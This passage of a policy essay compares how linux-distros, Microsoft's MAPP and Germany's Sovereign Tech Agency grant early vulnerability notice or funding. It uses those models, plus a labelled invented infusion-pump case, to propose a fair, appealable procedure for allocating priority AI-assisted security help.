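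The list has had lapses. Seifried (2012), a Red Hat employee, admits forgetting that the company MontaVista was a member in *Request for linux-distros vs openwall org membership*. In 2017 a volunteer compiled statistics on how long flaws had stayed secret. Solar Designer (2017), in *(linux-)distros list use statistics*, noticed two very long periods, of 96 and 28 days, both for Linux kernel flaws. Publishing the statistics let anyone compare the list's practice with its rules.

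Solar Designer also changed how the list detects inactive members. The administrator drew up 18 tasks, such as testing patches and checking proposed disclosure dates, and asked members to take responsibility for some of them, rather than sending messages to see who replied. A member that stops doing its task has to explain why. A member that leaks information must immediately tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, then investigate how far the leak went. Openwall can also remove members, as it did with Chrome OS in July 2025, though the note on that edit gives no reason.

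### Microsoft's Active Protections Program

Microsoft releases most security fixes once a month, and attackers study them to find the flaws they repair. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies the details early so that their products can block attacks on customers who have not yet installed the fixes. Applicants must sell products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers, build their own protections from the information, and sign a confidentiality agreement. They must not make or sell attack tools.

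Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* describes the membership requirements as objective and measurable but leaves the final decision to the company's "sole discretion". Microsoft also sells security products that compete with those of MAPP members, so it judges some of its own rivals. It lists members on its website, so outsiders can at least see whether an obvious competitor is missing.

Microsoft gives the information earlier to members it trusts more. New members get it 6 or 24 hours before the release, and experienced ones 5 days before. A small invited group helps test the guidance. Members in countries whose laws force companies to report flaws to others get it 6 hours before the release, without sample attack code. This rule is public and applies to every such country, whereas the US directive of June 2026 covered foreign nationals generally.

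MAPP has failed more seriously than linux-distros. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced the removal of the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech Technologies for breaching its confidentiality agreement. After attacks on Exchange email servers in 2021, Microsoft investigated at least two Chinese companies over a suspected leak, according to Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak*. In August 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software, Microsoft reduced some Chinese companies' access, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. Only the 2012 leak is established, while the other two are suspected.

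After 10 days, members of Microsoft's program must also report on the quality of the information. After 30 days, they must list the flaws they protected customers against and provide data on how the protections performed. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that don't meet these requirements. Glasswing's members have no comparable public duty, although such reports would show whether their early access was protecting anyone else.

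### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, funds work on open-source software that other software relies on. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as a subsidiary of a federal innovation agency and lists €17 million for its main fund in the 2024 budget. Applicants can come from anywhere in the world, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU website.

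Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Fund* sets out six criteria:

- prevalence, or how widely other technologies use the software
- relevance to important sectors, such as health care and energy
- vulnerability, meaning that nobody else pays enough for essential work
- public interest
- the feasibility and likely effect of the planned activities
- the applicants' expertise

Prevalence and relevance together roughly measure criticality, vulnerability corresponds to fragility, and the assessment of activities addresses whether help would change anything. The criteria therefore cover most of what should determine priority, and applicants can read guiding questions for each one in advance. The agency does not publish the criteria's weights, so rejected applicants can see which criteria it used but not how much each one counted.

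Agency staff first check an application against the criteria, which can take ten weeks. They then work out the details with the applicant and consult outside experts, which can take eight more weeks, and the legal work can take another eight. The published procedure has no appeal. In 2025 the process slowed further because Germany had no regular federal budget, and the agency warned of delays of several months. This is a serious weakness in a model for emergencies, since a public body that is independent of companies may have to wait for a parliament to pass a budget.

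The agency has changed its rules when they excluded the people it wanted to reach. Krakenbürger explains in *Submit your proposals* that the agency cut the minimum contract from €150,000 to €50,000 because the larger sum did not suit maintainers who could not take on the equivalent of full-time work. Even a €50,000 contract may be too much work for a volunteer with a day job. Each contract covers defined work, so support ends when that work is done unless the agency agrees to pay for more.

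| | linux-distros | MAPP | Sovereign Tech Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Up to 14 days' notice of flaws | Usually 6 hours to 5 days' notice | Contracts from €50,000 |
| Main test | Can the member use the notice to protect its users? | Can the member use the notice to protect Microsoft's customers? | Is the software important and short of support? |
| Who decides | Administrator, after public discussion | Microsoft | Agency, with advice from outside experts |
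| Known failures | Forgotten member, overlong secrecy | One confirmed breach, two suspected leaks | Long delays |
| How the benefit ends | Removal from the list | Suspension or expulsion | End of the contract |
| Published appeal | None | None | None |

All three publish their criteria, but neither the US government nor Google does so for early access to AI models. None of the three has a formal appeal process. That matters less for linux-distros because its discussions are public, so others can object to a bad decision.

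### Five possible deciders

Who decides which software gets priority AI protection affects whether the procedure can be fair. *Who decides who goes first?*, a paper on health care rationing, argues that giving the decision to a particular actor can strengthen or weaken the requirements of fairness. The table gives rough judgments of each kind of decider, based on how it has behaved or would probably behave.

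| Decider | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Secrecy | Reach beyond one country | Openness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Strong on models, weak on who relies on what | Days to weeks | Weak, since applicants are customers | Mixed: news of Mythos leaked | Wide, but subject to US controls | Weak |
| Governments | Strong on threats | Fast in a crisis, otherwise slow | Free of sales pressure, open to political pressure | Strong powers, attractive target | Weak | Strong only where a law grants rights |
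| Open-source foundations | Strong on open source, weak on closed products | Moderate | Mixed, since large companies fund them | Moderate | Wide | Moderate |
| Independent public-private body | Potentially broad | Slow to create | Strong if its funding is secure | Depends on its members | Possible | Potentially strong |
| Published formula with expert review | Good on packages, poor on private contracts | Quick shortlist, slower review | Strong if reviewers declare interests | Weak for the formula, good for evidence | Wide | Strong |

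AI companies have some defenders. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* calls Project Glasswing "the most robust attempt yet at meaningful self-governance" for the most advanced models. Fathom's *Project Glasswing is the Diagnosis, Not the Solution* also approves of the project's design, in which independent parties test a model under controlled access before release, but does not consider it a lasting answer. But Anthropic chose those parties, so they are a limited check on who gets into the project.

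Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for government selection. Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what organisations do. Research centres that already work for the Defense Department would check the government's tests of AI models, because the NSA currently both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. These centres depend on money from the government rather than AI companies, so they would be better at catching technical errors than political favouritism.

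Governments also tend to put their own countries first. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) proposes that governments of countries that produce advanced AI publish their criteria and process. It also proposes that they encourage AI companies to preserve access for allied countries' cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders, even when everyone else's access is restricted. With such a rule, a European hospital's defenders might have kept their tools under the June directive. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know whether the US framework permits sharing models with other governments.

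Foundations know open-source projects best, but they are competing to organise the same work. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, counts at least five initiatives announced within two months. They include the Linux Foundation's Akrites; a financial-sector alliance formed by one of the foundation's forums; and projects led by IBM and Red Hat, Chainguard, and NVIDIA. If each ranks projects separately, a popular library may get five offers of help while an obscure one gets none. Duplication is already a problem. Linux creator Linus Torvalds said in May that the kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to about 70.

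Anthropic itself suggested an independent body when it launched Glasswing, writing that a third-party organisation bringing together companies and the public sector "might be the ideal home" for such work in the medium term. It did not explain who would fund the body, appoint its members or have the power to overrule an AI company. *Who Can Say No?* instead recommends several partly independent centres, each able to act alone and monitor the others. This would protect against the capture of a single committee, but several centres that can each refuse may take longer to reach a decision than one body that has to give reasons.

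There is a small precedent for a funder giving up the decision. In 2025 the Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for digital rights lawsuits in Europe, handed its choice of grants to an outside group from the wider community. In June 2026 that group chose 16 projects from 86 applications, for a total of €500,000, according to the fund's *DFF funds 16 new legal actions for digital rights* (2026). The group and the applicants come from the same fairly small community, so members still need to step aside when they have ties to an applicant. An AI company could likewise let an outside group choose who gets its credits, while still deciding for itself who can use a dangerous model safely.

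A published formula with expert review is more a method than an institution, and any of the other four could use it. It would include the human review that Swierzy and colleagues recommend. The Sovereign Tech Agency uses a similar process, but with written criteria instead of a formula.

### An invented applicant

The procedure below is an illustration. No organisation uses it, and the project and all the numbers are invented.

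Two volunteers maintain a library that lets infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, exchange data with hospital record systems. Three manufacturers build it into their pumps. An independent panel can help 200 projects every six months and publishes the formula, criteria and weights it uses to choose them. The library has a Criticality Score of 0.3 and twelve public dependents, so the formula ranks it far below the shortlist.

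| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | A hospital engineer nominates the library and sends one manufacturer's list of the components in its pumps |
| 4 | Staff ask the two maintainers whether they want help and what kind, and they ask for a person, not a model |
| 6 | A reviewer who advises a pump manufacturer steps aside, and the panel appoints another |
| 15 | Three reviewers refuse the application and send written reasons |
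| 24 | The maintainers appeal with confirmation from the other two manufacturers |
| 35 | Different reviewers grant one engineer for two days a week, for 90 days |
| 110 | The panel reviews the results and decides whether to renew the grant before it ends on day 125 |

In the illustration, anyone may nominate a project, because the people who know how a component is used are often not its maintainers. The panel must answer every nomination. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* was a simple form of open nomination for a planned EU fund. Until 30 November 2026, the agency invited people inside and outside the EU to name one to three important projects and explain why they matter. The survey was not an application, and the agency did not promise to answer individual submissions.

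The reviewers refuse on day 15 because the evidence covers only 60 hospitals. That decision is reasonable, and the written reasons make it possible to correct. If the reviewers had cited only "limited reach," the maintainers would not know what evidence to look for. The other manufacturers' confirmation raises the number of hospitals to 700 and the estimated number of patients at risk almost twelvefold.

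Seven hundred hospitals is still a small number next to the users of a web browser, so the published weights must count the severity of harm as well as the number of people. Sovereign Tech Fund guidance from an earlier application round likewise did not base public interest on user numbers alone, and it included technologies that particularly vulnerable groups depend on.

The maintainers get an engineer because a model would only add to their list of unfixed flaws. The engineer checks what the panel's scans find and sends the maintainers tested fixes. The public record lists a grant to "a medical device component", with the date, the type of help, the reasons in general terms and the end date. It names the library only after the pumps have received the fixes, which may take many months.

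The procedure takes 35 days, compared with about six months at the Sovereign Tech Agency, but that is still too slow for some cases. If a researcher reported a serious flaw on day 10 with the 30-day deadline that Anthropic will use from January 2027, the secrecy period would end on day 40, leaving the engineer five days to help fix it.

### Objections and replies

The delay could lead to deaths in an emergency, so the panel needs a faster route. One official could grant two weeks of help on the day somebody reports a serious flaw, and the help would then stop unless the panel had reviewed and confirmed it. Reviewing afterwards is less careful than reviewing beforehand, but a mistaken grant of two weeks' engineering time does far less harm than an unpatched pump. Mistakenly granting access to a dangerous model would do more harm than a delay, since a thief needs only a few hours. Emergency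 grants should therefore provide people and checked findings, not access to the model.

Appeals also take up experts' time. Suppose the panel refuses 700 of 1,000 applications, a fifth of the refused applicants appeal, and each appeal takes two reviewers half a day. The 140 appeals would take 140 days of expert work, enough to assess 280 vulnerability reports at half a day each. The panel could limit each applicant to one appeal, based on new evidence or a procedural mistake. It could also reserve ten of its 200 places for successful appeals, so that it does not have to withdraw help from one project to correct an error about another. These limits will occasionally leave a bad decision in place, at worst until the next half-year.

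A more serious worry is that a public list will guide attackers. This matters most for components like the pump library, whose importance only a few people know, since everybody already knows that Windows and the Linux kernel matter. The precedents suggest that members who leak are a greater danger than outsiders who read the list. linux-distros and MAPP both name their members, and MAPP's recorded failures involved members suspected or found to have disclosed what they knew.

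The panel should publish its criteria and keep some entries confidential for a limited time. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a similar rule for a register of decisions about advanced AI, in which officials could classify what a record contains but not the fact that it exists. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that the government combine classified benchmarks with a public screening test for AI models, as it already uses public measures of chips in export controls. An outside auditor could see every name on the panel's list and publish how many places went to each sector, to customers of the funders, and to projects nominated by others. The public would then learn if nine-tenths of the help went to a funder's customers, without the audit revealing which systems to attack.

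The need for secrecy may also shrink. OpenJS Foundation's *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS* reports that in October 2026 the agency funded research that uses the JavaScript system Node.js to sort flaws by risk and test whether developers can fix some of them in public. A confidential entry no longer protects anything once the fix is public, so projects that can repair more flaws in the open would need less secrecy about the help they get.

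Finally, applicants will manipulate any metric that brings them help, as people did with the tea scheme's dependent counts. In the illustration, the formula just draws up a shortlist, so a project that inflates its numbers gains only a review. Nominators could cheat too, for example by submitting a letter from a friendly company that exaggerates how much it uses a library. Staff can ask the company for the component list of a shipped product, which is harder to fake. The panel can also copy MAPP and require a report on each grant after 30 days, since a project with a faked user base would struggle to name the hospitals that installed its patches.
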